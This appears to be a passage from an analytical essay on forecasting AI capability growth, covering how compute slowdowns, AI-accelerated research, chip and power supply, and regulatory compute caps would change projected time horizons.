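Growth in use has already slowed at Google. According to Pichai's figures, its monthly token volume grew about 49-fold in the year to May 2025 and 6.7-fold in the following year.

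### When training compute slows

For capability, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 6-fold a year, so effective compute grows 30-fold a year. Suppose METR's time horizon is a power of effective compute and is growing at its recent rate of 10-fold a year. If the growth of training compute halved on a log scale, it would be 2.2-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

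| Scenario | Effective compute, per year | Time horizon, per year | Time horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth continues | 30-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Compute growth halves, methods unaffected | 13-fold | 5.8-fold | 200-fold |
| Compute growth halves, progress in methods halves too | 5.5-fold | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |

A time trend gives the first row whatever happens to compute. The other two rows differ in whether progress in methods slows with compute, which matters more than the exact rate of that progress. If it doesn't slow, as in the second row, and methods improve 3-fold a year instead of 6-fold, the horizon grows at 70% of its old rate on a log scale. If they improve 13-fold, it grows at 81%. If progress in methods does slow with compute, the horizon grows at 50% of its old rate whichever of these rates is used.

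Progress in methods may slow when compute is scarce, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Epoch AI considers whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones a key question. If the most important advances show their benefits only with a lot of compute, a shortage of compute also holds back research. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is the case, since most of the gain appeared only at scale.

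### The forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker

Whitfill and colleagues assume that methods do slow with compute. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ E^λ·A^(1−β)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the gain from better algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. The second equation is Tadepalli's research equation with experiment compute in place of researchers. If E grows at a constant rate, A's growth rate eventually settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also each keep a constant share of a company's compute, and F is a power law, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of total research compute.

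One forecast uses estimates of OpenAI's spending for past compute and the company's own spending projections for compute to 2030. On the company's figures, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the past trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. If the growth rate of compute halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that the old trend would have reached in one year takes two, and one that it would have reached in four years takes eight, so the delays are one year and four years.

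Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained at several sizes with nearly the same methods. Time horizon rose with compute along similar straight lines on log-log axes across about four orders of magnitude. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation in the 30 data points, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model balanced size and training text. Because methods barely varied within each family, these results are evidence only for the first equation. They don't test whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, the assumption that determines whether the model forecasts half-speed or three-quarter-speed progress.

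They also checked two changes to the model. The first adds human researchers to the second equation, using OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The result would change more if AI did much of the research. With compute and effective research labour both growing 5-fold a year, the same formula gives a cut of about a third.

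The second change allows for diminishing returns, because the lines for two model families bent slightly at the top. The slowdown then delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. This correction is uncertain because it rests on that slight bend, but the main forecast appears to understate the delay if returns diminish.

The strongest objection is to the assumption that compute is the bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls compute bottlenecks one of the best arguments against runaway software progress, but argues that they need not be a hard limit. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model holds only while compute limits research more than labour does.

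Their dates are also outdated because the horizon is now doubling every 3.6 months instead of the seven they assumed. At that pace it would reach a month in mid-2027, before the slowdown in their scenario begins. The slowdown could still delay longer horizons.

METR's researchers had warned about this sensitivity in their original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Extrapolating from o1's 39-minute horizon, they found that reaching a one-month horizon would take about 4.8 years if horizons doubled every 218 days, and 2.4 years if they doubled every 3.6 months. They also expected compute limits to slow the trend somewhat, and AI to start automating much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, a length models have since passed.

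### When AI speeds up research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), is the best public evidence that this acceleration has begun. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal performance, compute and staffing data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its central estimate is that the pace doubled, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

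The table shows how several fitted constants change if algorithmic progress doubles while hardware, compute, staff and token use keep growing as before.

| Fitted constant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the price of fixed performance | 13-fold | 130-fold |
| Experience-curve learning rate, for tokens growing 10-fold | 54% | 77% |
| Yearly saving in training compute from better methods | 6-fold | 36-fold |
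| Returns to research, counting only staff | 1.07 | 2.14 |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to better methods | 46% | 63% |

The price figure is an upper estimate because it counts everything except hardware as algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for only a 3-fold yearly fall in price, doubling their rate of progress gives a total yearly fall of 39-fold.

The returns to research appear to double only because the staff count leaves out the AI. If AI supplied the extra research, total research input would have grown about 5.6-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the true returns would still be 1.07. A scaling law fitted to one set of methods also still holds, since it describes how those methods respond to compute. Whitfill and colleagues' ratio of horizon growth to compute growth no longer holds, because the horizon now grows faster on the same compute.

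A forecaster can easily count the speed-up twice. The recent 10-fold yearly growth in time horizons probably already includes much of AI's contribution, so doubling that rate again assumes a further acceleration. The opposite mistake is to fit one line through several years of data, which averages the old rate with the new one. Kinniment and colleagues find that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so changes in the growth rate may also become harder to spot.

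It is clearer that the speed-up has started than that it will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that fully improve themselves less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though one may still exist.

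In Tadepalli's model, the research work that still needs people is unlikely to be the bottleneck, because each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of it. But the model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, and some short tasks that call for judgment, such as designing evaluations, may stay with people for longer. Efficiency progress is the more uncertain input. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

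AI researchers also need compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. If spending started at about $600 per researcher per day, six more doublings would take it above $38,000. Companies would run out of money or chips long before such growth had lasted a year.

### Chips, power and spending in 2026

Forecasters have for some time expected compute growth to slow. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. With these delays, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch AI expected investors to check the returns before each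 increase in spending, and it accepted that companies might shorten the delays.

The data since then show slower growth in chip supply but no general slowdown in spending.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | About 6-fold | 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| World's total AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold | Year to late 2026 |
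| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | Since August 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | Since mid-2024 |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 1.8-fold | Year to third quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | Recent trend |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | Recent trend |

The first two rows come from Bogaart and colleagues, who report signs of a further slowdown since 2024. The signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Supply can also rise abruptly. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in one quarter as in the quarter before.

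Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre doubles every seven months. Its *AI data centers* reports that the largest site's power capacity doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. This is slightly faster than the 2.1-fold annual growth in frontier power demand that Epoch AI projected in 2025. Power has therefore not yet slowed the growth of the largest sites, although it could still limit total capacity.

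*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that capital spending by the four big technology companies exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter. An 84% rise in spending, with chips that give 1.49 times as much performance per dollar, would buy about 2.7 times as much compute, close to the measured growth in capacity. The companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports strong demand for AI at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. In late 2026, supply looks like a tighter limit than demand.

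Growth in spending can overstate growth in compute when chips become more expensive. If the 48% rise in chip rents that Tunguz reported applied to all of OpenAI's compute, tripling its spending would only about double its compute. The real effect is smaller because long contracts fix many prices.

These figures make the halving scenario plausible within a few years. Once the largest runs stop taking a rising share of the world's chips, training compute can grow only as fast as total capacity. The latest figure for capacity growth is 2.6-fold a year, close to the scenario's 2.2-fold. In 2025 Epoch AI thought companies could keep up 5-fold growth for another one to two years by devoting more of their compute to training. A halving in the next year is possible but less likely than one by 2030.

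A speed-up from AI research has better support in the short run, because METR has already measured one. The two breaks could also overlap, with AI raising research output while chip supply limits experiments. It is unclear whether they would cancel out, because nobody knows how far extra AI researchers can make up for missing experiments.

### Building the scenarios

The first step is to identify the input that drives the forecast. This is cumulative output for an experience curve, training compute for a scaling law, and research (including research done by AI) for algorithmic progress. A time trend has no explicit input, so the forecaster has to ask what kept the trend steady in the past.

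The next step is to ask whether that input will keep growing at the same rate until the target date. Large data centres take so long to build that companies must already have started most of those that will open in 2028. Evidence about supply two years ahead is therefore better than evidence about demand or research. Beyond the projects under way, the forecaster has little to rely on except the past trend and judgement.

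The forecaster then calculates the result for each answer. For a time horizon two years ahead, the capability scenarios above give growth of 100-fold, 34-fold and 10-fold. The forecaster should report all three with a probability for each, and state which observations would favour one over another. Growth in total research compute would help distinguish them, but progress at a company whose compute had stopped growing would be better evidence.

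Averaging the scenarios into one number hides the disagreement between them. If a 13-fold and a 3.4-fold price fall are equally likely, their geometric mean is 6.6-fold, which neither method predicts. Each scenario also needs its own error bars for ordinary shocks, because a formula fitted to past noise does not include the chance that the trend itself will change.

### Subsidies and limits on compute

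When a policy changes one input while the others continue as before, the forecaster needs to know the effect of that input alone. For a subsidy, that is the share of the fall in cost that output causes, which was about half in the wartime data. A government that subsidized AI use should therefore not expect the full 54% fall in price per doubling that the fitted curve gives, especially if research does more to lower the price than serving tokens does.

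A limit on compute raises the same difficulty. If a regulator caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP but methods keep improving 6-fold a year, a run at the cap two years later would be as good as a run of 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. Effective compute would still grow at 53% of its old rate on a log scale.

Whitfill and colleagues' model gives nearly the same answer if the cap covers only training runs and experiment compute keeps growing as before. With their value of 0.95 for λ/β, time horizons would then grow at 49% of their old rate. If the cap also froze experiment compute, growth in their model would eventually fall towards zero.

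Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN argues that this is bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, since a developer with a small, unmonitored cluster might soon train dangerous models. The argument is sound if the developer knows Anthropic's methods, but rivals may not know them.

Tadepalli proposes limiting efficiency progress instead. In the model, holding the returns at or below 1 prevents a self-sustaining acceleration. This means lowering them by about 6% at the central estimate, or by 60% at 2.52, the top of the estimated range. A regulator would first need to measure efficiency in frontier models much more accurately, since existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

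Companies will also shift effort towards whatever a limit doesn't cover. Kaplan, for example, expects them to shift towards reinforcement learning if regulators limit pretraining loss. A forecast fitted to the years before the limit doesn't include this shift, so the forecaster has to add it as another scenario.
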